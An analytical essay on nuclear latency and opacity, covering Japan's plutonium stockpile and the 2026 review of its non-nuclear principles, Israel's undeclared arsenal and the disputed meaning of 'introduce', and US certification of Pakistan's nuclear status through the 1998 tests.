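A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper is harder to reconcile with the official account. It recommended that Japan refrain from having nuclear weapons for the time being, but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and ensure that nobody obstructed this. That is close to the standard definition of hedging. But the paper was only a planning document, and no public record shows that a cabinet adopted it or that the engineers who designed Rokkasho followed it.

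Politicians have sometimes said much the same in public. In 2002 Ichiro Ozawa, then leader of an opposition party, warned China that plutonium from Japan's power stations could supply thousands of warheads. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued that Japan did not need nuclear weapons but should keep its reactors, because the ability to make a warhead quickly was a tacit deterrent. Neither man was announcing policy, but both described civilian plants as having a military use, which Japan officially denies.

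### The review under Takaichi

Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 and soon declined to assure parliament that Japan's revised security strategy would keep the three non-nuclear principles. According to Hung, she wrote in a 2024 book that the ban on introducing nuclear weapons into the country was unrealistic, and as a minister she had asked for the promise to "adhere" to the principles to be removed from the current strategy, which the cabinet adopted in 2022.

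The review is about letting American nuclear weapons into Japan and does not propose that Japan make its own, although at least one person close to Takaichi has favoured that. In October 2026 she told parliament that Japan was still upholding the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording, according to a Nikkei report relayed in Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that by November the government was considering keeping the principles and adding an exception for emergencies. The exception would build on a March 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister. He said that if Japan's security depended on a temporary port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide, at the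 risk of its political future, and explain itself to the public.

The matter was still open in early December 2026. A government panel's draft advice calls for keeping the "basic philosophy" of the principles, according to another Jiji report, *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026). The panel may hold its last meeting on 7 December, and the cabinet is likely to revise the documents in the second half of the month. "Basic philosophy" would fit either keeping the third principle intact or making an exception to it, which may be why the drafters chose it. The government is also considering removing a mention of the principles from its arms export rules, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), which cites the newspaper Asahi. It did not attend this week's review conference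 of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, even as an observer, according to Global Issues' *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review as Its Non-Nuclear Principles Come Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Beijing treats all this as evidence about Japan's intentions. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a Xinhua column (Lu, 2026), calls the exception the easiest first step towards Japan's nuclear ambitions. The column is state commentary with an obvious purpose. An exception for visiting ships would add nothing to Japan's ability to build a warhead, and it would bring the declared policy closer to Cold War practice. But the credibility of a promise that outsiders cannot check depends heavily on its record, and each proposed exception gives a suspicious neighbour something to cite. A Japanese Foreign Ministry official quoted by Sankei similarly judged that the risks of foreign reaction outweighed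 the benefits.

### By-product or hedge

The benign reading is that the stockpile is left over from a failed energy plan. The RSIS commentary takes this view and presents Japan as proof that latency need not lead to weapons. Japan's handling of its plutonium supports this reading, because a country planning to build a bomb quickly would not leave most of its plutonium in Britain and France or accept a plant almost thirty years behind schedule.

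Those who see a hedge can answer that a weapons option doesn't need 44 tonnes. The plutonium already in Japan is ample, so delays at Rokkasho barely weaken the option. Even without a bomb, a hedge can deter an adversary who fears provoking Japan into building one, reassure Japanese leaders who doubt American protection, and give Washington a reason to keep that protection credible. In the talk *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024), a former US official responsible for non-proliferation, hopes that Japan's plutonium and its longer-range missiles give Xi Jinping pause. He argues that, with China growing stronger and American commitments in doubt, a latent Japan is better than either a Japan without the option or an armed one. But his evidence that latency deters comes from Iran, and he offers no sign that Chinese leaders have held back because of Japan's plutonium.

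Both readings can be true. Energy policy is a better explanation than any weapons plan for why Japan built the plants and accumulated the stock. The 1969 paper and Ishiba's remarks show that some officials and politicians valued the weapons option that came with them. A ministry might keep supporting an uneconomic plant because of jobs, promises to local governments and a vague sense that it could be useful one day, without anyone deciding to hedge. In that case, even a complete set of cabinet papers might not settle what Japan intends.

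### South Korea says it aloud

Japan built its enrichment and reprocessing plants first and has denied any military purpose ever since. South Korea has a large nuclear power industry but neither enrichment nor commercial reprocessing plants, and its agreement with Washington does not give it the advance consent to reprocess that Japan has. Yet many of its politicians and some former officials now urge it to acquire "nuclear latency". Levite and Dalton note that these advocates explicitly mean the ability to develop nuclear weapons, so they are in effect asking for a hedge.

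This is unusually candid, and it could hurt South Korea's efforts to obtain enrichment and reprocessing. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. President Lee Jae-myung's government says it wants the technology for fuel and has no plan to build a bomb, but it has to make that case while prominent South Koreans describe the same plants as a route to one. South Korea's 2004 disclosure of past undeclared experiments makes the Lee government harder to believe. Japan obtained American consent before its own politicians began to say publicly that its plutonium could be used for weapons.

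## Israel: a capability neither confirmed nor denied

Israel's government won't say whether it has nuclear weapons, whereas Japan publishes its plutonium stock and asks others to trust its intentions. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Israel has about 90 warheads, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. Israel's only standing public commitment is not to be the first in the region to "introduce" nuclear weapons. Declassified American documents show that American and Israeli officials could not agree on what "introduce" meant, and that their leaders then found the disagreement useful.

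### What makes a policy opaque

The Israeli historian Avner Cohen and the editor Benjamin Frankel set out the idea of opaque proliferation in a 1990 essay, which Choi (2017) summarises in *Opaque Nuclear Strategy*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis. They took the American bomb project as their model of visible proliferation and divided it into eight stages. The first three are basic reactors and staff, plants for weapons-grade material, and the know-how to build a bomb. The fourth is a full-scale test followed by a political declaration, and the last four are delivery systems, doctrine, a large arsenal and deployment. An opaque state pauses at the fourth stage or skips it, because the norm against new nuclear powers means an open test would harm it in a way that it did not harm the first five nuclear powers.

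Cohen and Frankel list seven features of an opaque state. It conducts no nuclear tests, denies having the weapons, makes no direct nuclear threats, has no military doctrine for using them and does not deploy them. It also permits no open debate and keeps the programme separate from its other policies. Israel fits the list imperfectly. It declines to comment more often than it denies having the weapons, and Cohen (2008) writes in a later book chapter, *Israel*, that the country did go on to deploy them, though cautiously. The list is a better guide to what an opaque state lets others see than to what it has.

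Opacity works only if other states believe the arsenal exists, unlike South Africa's secrecy. It also differs from latency, because a latent state has no weapon to acknowledge, and from ambiguity about intentions, as with Japan, where outsiders wonder what a future cabinet might decide. If an Israeli prime minister confirmed the arsenal, few foreign governments would learn anything new about Israel's capability, but all of them would have to decide how to respond.

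The policy is called *amimut* in Hebrew. In an introduction for the National Security Archive, Cohen describes it as a combination of secrecy, ambiguity and taboo. The taboo extends well beyond the government. Israeli military censors make journalists attribute any mention of the country's nuclear weapons to "foreign sources", and most Israelis accept the restriction.

### A textile factory in the desert

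Israel secretly began building its nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. In early 1960, American diplomats saw the construction from an Israeli helicopter and asked what it was. Their escort, a Finance Ministry official, told them it was a textile factory, according to *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program confronts a new reality* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. American intelligence identified the site in December 1960.

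At that stage, Israel's leaders may have had no settled purpose to conceal. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister who started the project, described it to close colleagues as a way to create options for future leaders, and Cohen finds no formal decision by him to build a bomb. Even so, the plans included a deep underground plant for extracting weapons-grade plutonium.

President Kennedy feared that 20 or 30 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade or two. His administration and Johnson's arranged for specialists from the US Atomic Energy Commission to visit Dimona roughly once a year. The visitors never found the underground plant. According to a 2024 Israeli television documentary cited in the CNN report, the Israelis walled off the lift to it before the visitors arrived. The visitors twice cleared the site after tours that the Israelis had deliberately cut short, although American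 intelligence remained suspicious.

Israel had reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966, according to Cohen and Burr's *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006). Yet in a paper prepared for a meeting between the two countries' leaders in January 1968, the State Department still judged that Israel had not started a programme to produce a nuclear weapon. The team that made the last visit, in July 1969, complained that the Israelis had restricted the visit too tightly for a full examination, according to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's collection *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). The team also blamed Washington, which it said was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort".

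The visits could test whether the Israelis had described the reactor correctly, but not whether they had left anything out. They may have been worse than no visits, because Israel could cite them as reassurance. Later that month its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, answered American worries by saying that the visits gave the United States a close look at what Israel was doing.

### What "introduce" means

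Israel promised, first privately and then publicly, not to introduce nuclear weapons. Cohen, in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, dates the promise to the mid-1960s, before Israel had a nuclear weapon. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol forbade a full-scale test, partly to keep the promise credible.

In November 1968 Rabin was negotiating to buy American F-4 Phantom aircraft. Paul Warnke, the Pentagon official negotiating with him, wanted Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty as part of the deal, and asked what "introduce" meant. Warnke thought a country introduced nuclear weapons once it had all their physical components. Rabin, giving what he called a personal view, said that introduction required a test or a public acknowledgement. Warnke told Cohen years later that this answer led him to conclude Israel already had the bomb, a reasonable inference because a country without nuclear weapons would have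 little use for a definition that allowed it to possess them.

Warnke could not press the point because President Johnson had told him to back off. The two governments disagreed about what Israel had promised, and in the letters that completed the sale, each reserved its own interpretation (Burr and Cohen, 2014, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program*).

### The choices in 1969

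Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. In February Warnke urged the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to put heavy pressure on Israel. On 11 April Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), a secret study of the Israeli programme. He excluded the arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose staff had been inside Dimona.

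The departments agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and promise not to produce nuclear weapons, but they disagreed on how to get it to do so. The State Department preferred to start with persuasion and threaten to withhold arms only if that failed. The Pentagon wanted to make more demands, more quickly, and to be firm from the start. At a meeting in June a CIA representative said that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. Even David Packard, the deputy defence secretary and one of the strongest advocates of pressure, said he could accept a secret research programme if Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy weapons. In July he warned Laird that failing to press Israel would involve the United States "in a conspiracy with Israel".

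Kissinger was moving towards a more modest aim, to keep Israel from publicly acknowledging whatever it had. In a July memorandum he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He thought the United States could not make Israel destroy weapons it might already have, but could perhaps persuade it to keep quiet about them. The only serious threat available was to withhold the Phantom jets, and Nixon was unwilling to do that.

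On 29 July Packard and Elliot Richardson, a senior State Department official, asked Rabin three questions without making that threat, and he answered none of them. They asked whether "non-introduction" meant that Israel would not possess nuclear weapons, whether it would sign the treaty, and whether it would refrain from producing or deploying its Jericho missile for three years.

Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September. A State Department briefing had warned him that Israel might well have a bomb already. No record of the conversation has surfaced, so accounts of the bargain depend on what officials wrote afterwards. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably admitted, directly or by implication, that Israel had a weapons capability, but they call this informed speculation. Nixon's request to her is better documented. Kissinger later reminded him that he had stressed that Israel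 should "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and should not begin a test programme.

Rabin's answers reached Nixon on 7 October. Rabin said that Israel would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972 and that its next government would consider the treaty. He answered the question about possession by saying that Israel would not become "a nuclear power". Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin replied only that his government preferred its own wording.

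On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The White House let the Dimona visits lapse without telling the officials who arranged them, and in June a State Department desk officer was still trying to schedule the next one.

### How a promise can stay true

Israel's promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East survived because nobody had settled what "introduce" meant. The table applies the two definitions from 1968 to the same events.

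| What Israel does | Warnke's definition: having the components | Rabin's definition: a test or an announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Makes every part of a bomb and stores them separately | Broken | Kept |
| Assembles the bomb and says nothing | Broken | Kept |
| Tests a bomb openly | Broken | Broken |
| Announces that it has a bomb | Broken | Broken |

Israel had no weapon when it first made the promise, so the statement was true under either definition. Most listeners would have taken it to mean that Israel would not have nuclear weapons. As the programme advanced, Rabin privately offered a narrower meaning, which Washington neither accepted nor publicly rejected. Israel kept using the same public sentence, although it was true only in the narrow sense by the time Israel had a bomb. The phrase "not be the first" also allowed Israel to follow openly if another country in the region went first.

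The later wording was looser still. On 15 October 1969 Rabin formally defined "introduction" as turning a non-nuclear weapons country into a nuclear weapons country. Kissinger told Nixon that this would let the administration record an Israeli assurance that it would remain a non-nuclear state "as defined in the NPT". But because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off date, Israel could never become a nuclear-weapon state in that sense, however many bombs it built. Kissinger chose to read the assurance as accepting the treaty's ban on making or acquiring weapons. On that reading, Israel may already have been in breach when Rabin gave it. Either way, the assurance did little to limit Israel, though it gave the White House what Kissinger called "a rationale for standing down".

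A government could use similar wording about AI. It might promise not to "deploy" any system above a dangerous capability level, run one inside its own intelligence service, and later explain that by "deploy" it meant release to the public.

### Why Washington kept quiet

The understanding allowed Israel to keep its programme and go on buying American weapons. American officials also shielded the programme from criticism at the United Nations and the IAEA.

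Washington's gains are less obvious. State Department officials expected much of the world to blame the United States if Israel became known as a nuclear power. They also feared that Arab governments would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries undecided about the new treaty would refuse to sign it. *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) compares 13 nuclear programmes and finds that the United States concealed what it knew about five of them, including Israel's. In those five cases, officials doubted that exposure would stop the programme and expected it to encourage others. The internal memoranda on Israel fit this explanation well, although Nixon's reluctance to fight Israel's American supporters would also have favoured concealment.

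The silence did little to stop the news from spreading. In July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that the US government assumed Israel had an atomic bomb or the parts for one. The Arab governments that Washington hoped to keep in doubt could read the report, and Egypt's president had warned of an Israeli bomb as early as 1960. But they still had no official statement that would have forced them to respond.

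Congress, however, depended on officials for an authoritative answer. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew. The CIA believed that Israel had produced nuclear weapons, but State Department officials wanted to reply much more vaguely. They argued that a plain answer, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact". The department refused to endorse the CIA's estimate even in a classified hearing. An arrangement meant to manage foreign reactions had become a reason to withhold information from Congress. The US government still generally refuses to declassify documents that would confirm it knows Israel has nuclear weapons, although it has released one such document, a 1974 intelligence estimate.

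### War, a flash and a whistleblower

Israel's unacknowledged bomb did not prevent a limited attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, but a declared one might not have prevented it either. In the 1960s Israeli strategists had identified four situations that might justify using a nuclear weapon: an invasion reaching populated areas inside Israel's original borders, the destruction of its air force, devastating or chemical attacks on its cities, and a nuclear attack. *Unraveling the Myth of Opacity*, an article critical of the policy, argues that deterrence failed, since Egypt knew about the arsenal and attacked anyway. That conclusion is too strong, because the Egyptian and Syrian armies were trying to recover land that Israel had occupied in 1967.

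Israel made no public show of its nuclear capability even in the worst days of that war. The head of its atomic energy commission told his staff to stop communicating in writing. But Israeli planners had already seen that a government that has never admitted to having a bomb cannot easily threaten to use it, and they concluded that Israel would have to demonstrate a bomb before using one. The demonstration would end opacity in the middle of a crisis, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

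On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces that pattern. A scientific panel appointed by the White House concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid striking the satellite. Many intelligence analysts and government scientists disagreed, and the question remains open. Suspicion fell on Israel, perhaps with South African help.

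If Israel did test a device, whether it broke its promise depends on what Rabin said in the 1968 conversation would count as introducing nuclear weapons. In Cohen and Burr's 2006 article, Rabin says that introduction required both a test and a public declaration, but in their 2014 account he says that either would do. A secret test would break the promise only under the second version. It would also have violated the restraint that Nixon asked of Meir. The Carter administration had reasons to welcome an inconclusive answer, since an American finding against Israel could have triggered penalties under US law, but that doesn't show that the panel was wrong.

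Seven years later the evidence was far harder to dismiss. In October 1986 the *Sunday Times* published photographs and descriptions of the underground plant at Dimona from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the plant. Israeli agents had already abducted him in Rome, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Analysts used his information to estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons. Cohen found that Norway, which had sold Israel heavy water for the reactor, was the only Western country where the revelations became a political issue. Even Arab governments reacted mildly. They could treat a technician's photographs as an allegation, but could not have treated a statement from the prime minister that way.

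Ministers have come close to making such a statement. In December 2006, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert named Israel alongside nuclear-armed countries in a German television interview. Jeffrey Lewis, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Israel’s bomb*, called this in effect a confirmation, but Olmert's office said that nothing had changed. In 2023, heritage minister Amichai Eliyahu said in a radio interview that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was one option, and Benjamin Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings. In July 2026, Netanyahu mentioned a meeting about the "textile factory" with the head of the atomic energy commission. Remarks like these have not ended the policy, because other governments have been content to accept the official line as Israel's position.

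### Is the silence worth keeping?

Supporters of opacity say it lets Israel deter its enemies without provoking them into building their own bombs. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN in 2026 that an open declaration might increase the pressure on other countries in the region to follow. Cohen's 2008 chapter reports that most Israeli analysts think the policy has helped stabilise the region, and that many believe it contributed to peace with Egypt.

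The record since the 1960s is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much harder other governments in the region would have pursued the bomb if Israel had declared its arsenal. Egypt, Iraq and Libya all pursued nuclear programmes and failed, while Iran became a threshold state. Cohen judges that opacity probably had a moderating influence, though not enough to prevent these attempts. Israel also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, so Iraq's failure is weak evidence that opacity helped. Critics add that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb partly because Israel had one.

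Cohen, who has done more than anyone to document the policy, wants Israel to abandon it. His first objection is that it is undemocratic. The Arms Control Association's *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, a review of his book *The Worst-Kept Secret*, explains that the United States holds annual budget hearings and public reviews of doctrine for its nuclear forces, whereas Israel does nothing comparable. Cohen agrees with the policy's defenders that Israelis overwhelmingly support it. But this support formed under censorship and a strong taboo, so it is weaker evidence of informed consent than it appears.

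He also objects that the policy exposes the United States to accusations of a double standard and blocks arms control. Israel says it favours a Middle East free of nuclear weapons once there is peace, but governments can hardly negotiate the removal of weapons their owner does not admit having. *The Worst-Kept Secret*, an essay in The Cairo Review, answers that there is no evidence openness would ease Israel's diplomatic problems, and that it would force neighbouring states to react. This is a serious objection to a sudden announcement, but a weaker one to giving elected representatives more information in confidence.

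### Congress asks again

American legislators made much the same request in 2026. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran earlier that year, and in March an Iranian missile struck the town of Dimona, near the nuclear site. On 4 May, thirty House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They said Congress had not received the information it needed about the region's nuclear balance or the risk of escalation (Rostampour, 2026, *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*). They asked the administration to hold Israel to the standard of transparency it expects of other countries.

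The State Department referred questions about Israel's capabilities to the Israeli government, according to *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, from Rep. Joaquin Castro's office. When Castro asked Rubio at a hearing in June whether Israel has nuclear capabilities, Rubio replied that "most of the world assesses that they do", and added that neither the US nor the Israeli government had acknowledged it. He attributed the claim to foreigners, much as Israeli censors require journalists to do.

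Castro has since told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that he will use the majority's powers to get an answer in the next Congress, according to a Turkish summary of the interview, Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Their committees could press for classified briefings, which would leave the public policy intact unless somebody leaked them.

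## India and Pakistan: when a declaration would trigger penalties

American officials could choose to keep quiet about Israel's bomb, but they had less choice with Pakistan. From 1985 the president had to certify to Congress every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device, and if he could not, most American aid would stop. Pakistan was the main channel for American help to the rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan, so the United States stood to lose almost as much as Pakistan if the aid stopped.

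### India's "peaceful" explosion

The laws behind this arrangement followed India's first nuclear explosion, which took place underground at Pokhran in Rajasthan on 18 May 1974. India's government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had no plans for weapons. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. If India had called the device a bomb, it would have admitted breaking that promise.

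The label was more plausible then than it sounds now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and releasing natural gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to sign, offered members a share of any benefits from such explosions. But a nuclear device that can move earth can also destroy a city, and no measurement at the site could have shown what India meant to do next. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the team, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

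### Four laws and their triggers

Congress responded with penalties tied mostly to what a country did, regardless of its stated purpose. *Confrontation and Retreat* (Hathaway, 2000) summarises the Symington, Glenn and Pressler amendments. A fourth law, the Solarz Amendment, also mattered in Pakistan's case. The table follows Hathaway's summary and the current wording in the U.S. Code.

| Law | What triggers the penalty | How the president can keep aid flowing |
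|---|---|---|
| Symington, 1976 | A country supplies or receives enrichment technology outside international safeguards | Certify that a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests, and that he has reliable assurances the country will not develop nuclear weapons |
| Glenn, 1977 (reprocessing) | A country supplies or receives reprocessing technology | Certify that a cut-off would harm non-proliferation aims or US security |
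| Glenn, 1977 (explosions) | A non-nuclear-weapon state explodes a nuclear device | Obtain a new law from Congress |
| Solarz, 1985 | A non-nuclear-weapon state illegally exports American goods for making a nuclear device | Certify that a cut-off would harm non-proliferation aims or US security |
| Pressler, 1985 | The president fails to certify Pakistan that year | Certify that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device, and that aid will significantly reduce the risk of its getting one |

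Under the Symington, Glenn and Solarz amendments, a country loses aid only if the president finds that it has committed a specified act, so aid continues if the president makes no finding. The Pressler Amendment reversed this default, so aid stopped if the president said nothing.

But the president had to certify only that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear weapon, which was fairly easy. Senator John Glenn and others had wanted him to certify that Pakistan was not developing one either. The Reagan administration and its supporters won the narrower version, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Given what American intelligence already knew about Pakistan's purchases, Reagan could hardly have signed Glenn's version.

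### Zia's assurances

President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 under the Symington Amendment, after the United States discovered that Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), Pakistani officials insisted on their country's "unfettered right" to do as it wished. When American negotiators warned Foreign Minister Agha Shahi against a test, he reportedly replied that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it, not using it.

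The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington now needed Pakistan. The Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the Symington penalty for five years, on the condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a bomb. Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, the general who ruled Pakistan, assured an American envoy that he would neither develop nor test a bomb.

In 1982 American intelligence found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres abroad of the kind used in nuclear explosives. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia. In conversation Zia accepted that the American information must be right, but in his written reply he called it a "total fabrication". Walters thought Zia was saving face. Zia also had a practical reason to keep the admission off paper, because Walters had told him the law obliged the administration to inform Congress.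 Walters concluded that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. By November Secretary of State George Shultz was warning Reagan of "overwhelming evidence" that Zia had broken his assurances.

When Reagan met Zia in December 1982, he told him that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards or reprocess fuel without them. In September 1984 Reagan added a ban on enriching uranium above 5 per cent. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) shows that American officials disagreed about how plainly to threaten Zia. Kenneth Adelman, head of the US arms control agency, wanted an explicit warning that aid would end. He feared that vaguer language would lead Zia to expect American help even while Pakistan stockpiled weapons. Reagan wrote only that higher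 enrichment would have "the same implications" for the relationship as the other forbidden steps.

Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making or exploding a nuclear device and would do nothing to embarrass Reagan's administration. He didn't mention the 5 per cent limit.

### What "possess" left out

In June 1986 Adelman reported to the White House that Pakistan had enriched uranium far enough for "one or more nuclear devices", and that Zia had "lied to us again". The next month State Department officials wrote in a briefing book for a visit by Pakistan's prime minister that Kahuta at full capacity could supply several devices a year, but that Pakistan did not possess one. Reagan certified Pakistan on 27 October, although intelligence reports described dramatic recent progress towards a weapon, according to a newspaper article of the time, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*.

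Reagan's statement that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device was probably defensible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had heard from a source that Pakistan "produced an atomic weapon" in October 1985, but it was still trying to confirm the report that December. A country with enriched uranium and a warhead design does not have a device until it makes the parts and, on the narrowest reading, assembles them. Zia could therefore break his promise on enrichment without making Reagan's statement untrue. Reagan's claim that aid would significantly reduce the risk of a Pakistani bomb was much weaker, since work at Kahuta had advanced throughout the years of aid, but it was a prediction that nobody could disprove on the day he signed.

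Pakistanis used the same gap in public. In early 1987 A. Q. Khan, the scientist behind the enrichment programme, spoke of a "nuclear weapons capability", and Zia declared that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. Both men were warning India without saying that Pakistan possessed a weapon. Richard Murphy, the State Department official responsible for the region, was worried about what Pakistan might do visibly. He wrote that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross without "blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President".

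That July, American customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. In August a senior American diplomat, Michael Armacost, told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent. Zia laughed and said the United States "will have to accept my word". On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez, and Reagan certified Pakistan the same day, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

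A month later Reagan invoked the Solarz Amendment over the Pervez case and immediately waived the penalty on security grounds. Because the Solarz Amendment had a waiver, he could acknowledge the smuggling and still send the aid. The Pressler Amendment had no waiver at the time, so he could send the aid only by certifying that Pakistan had no device. A waiver made it easier to tell the truth, although it also weakened the penalty. Representative James Leach had complained in July that the Solarz law put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable".

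The declassified files also show why American officials might not have welcomed candour from Zia. The Wilson Center's account concludes that they feared a truthful description of Pakistan's nuclear work would make certification impossible. They wanted information, and kept spying on the programme and pressing Zia about it in private, but they did not want his government to make an admission that they would have to report to Congress. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that in other cases officials hid what they knew for fear of encouraging other countries. With Pakistan, US law gave them a more immediate reason to do so.

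### The end of certification

President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan for the last time on 5 October 1989. Bush (1989), *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, covers in one sentence both the absence of a device and the benefits of aid. Officials knew by then that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines.

The evidence then became harder to reconcile with the wording. *A leaf from history*, an account in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, says the CIA concluded that Pakistan had machined uranium metal into bomb cores. Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, reported that Pakistan was not making a bomb, but warned that Bush could not issue the certification unless Pakistan melted down the cores. Bush withheld it in October 1990. Pakistan therefore could not take delivery of 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered,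 as Senator Larry Pressler recalled in the Congressional Record (1995).

By then the Soviet army had been out of Afghanistan for more than a year and a half, so the United States had much less to lose by cutting off aid. But the withdrawal cannot be the whole explanation, because Bush had certified Pakistan eight months after it. The cores also mattered, though if American intelligence had found them in 1986, Reagan's officials would have had a strong incentive to argue that separate cores were not a device.

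Once the penalty was in force, Pakistan had less reason to deny what it had, and its officials privately discussed parts that Zia had insisted did not exist. *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023) describes a British diplomatic record of talks in Islamabad after the Gulf War with Bartholomew, a senior American official. The Pakistanis said they had met American conditions on producing highly enriched uranium and turning it into metal, but for domestic political reasons they would not destroy their existing cores and components. Bartholomew offered them political cover but said the American president could not certify Pakistan while it kept the cores.

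In 1994 Congress tightened the Glenn Amendment's definition of a nuclear explosive device to cover any such device, "whether assembled or disassembled" (Grimmett 2001, *Nuclear Sanctions*). A state could no longer argue that it had no device just because it kept the parts of a bomb in separate rooms.

### The 1998 tests

In May 1998, after decades of careful wording about their nuclear capabilities, India and Pakistan both chose to declare them. India announced three underground nuclear tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told parliament that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and that this status was not for others to grant. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

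India and Pakistan had different reasons to accept the penalties. India faced nuclear-armed neighbours and saw its diplomatic options narrowing after members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016). According to the same post, Pakistan was ahead of India in usable nuclear capability by 1998, with Chinese help. Pakistan was responding to India and had already lost its American military aid.

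President Clinton imposed the Glenn penalties on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May, the first time any president had used them. Any nuclear explosion was enough to trigger them, so neither country could have avoided the penalties by calling its device peaceful. Vajpayee's declaration did not help India either, because the law uses the treaty's 1967 cut-off date, which makes India a non-nuclear-weapon state. The penalties ended most aid, arms sales and government credit. They also stopped American banks from lending to either government, and required the US government to oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank.

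Congress had provided no way to end these penalties, but it began to soften them within two months. In July 1998 it exempted farm export credits, whose loss would have hurt American farmers as well as their customers. That October it let the president waive many of the other penalties for a year, and in 1999 it made that power indefinite. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries.

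### How a penalty distorts a declaration

The two cases suggest a sequence that could occur wherever a declared status carries a heavy automatic penalty:

1. Lawmakers attach the penalty to a defined line, such as possessing or exploding a device.
2. The state works out what the definition omits and goes that far. Pakistan enriched uranium and sought bomb parts, but did not test.
3. If the state wants to do something that looks like crossing the line, it looks for another name for it, as India did in 1974.
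4. The government that would have to impose the penalty finds that doing so would hurt its own interests. It reads the definition narrowly and avoids receiving an admission it would have to act on.
5. The official answer stays the same while the capability grows, until the evidence becomes too plain or the penalty becomes cheap to impose.

A vaguer line would not necessarily help. Adelman objected in 1984 that an unclear threat would encourage Zia to keep going, and Reagan's letter did not stop him. *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) starts from the premise that a state can exploit weaknesses in any line, whether it is drawn at enrichment, weapon-building or testing. A government choosing among these lines is partly choosing which kind of evasion it would rather face.

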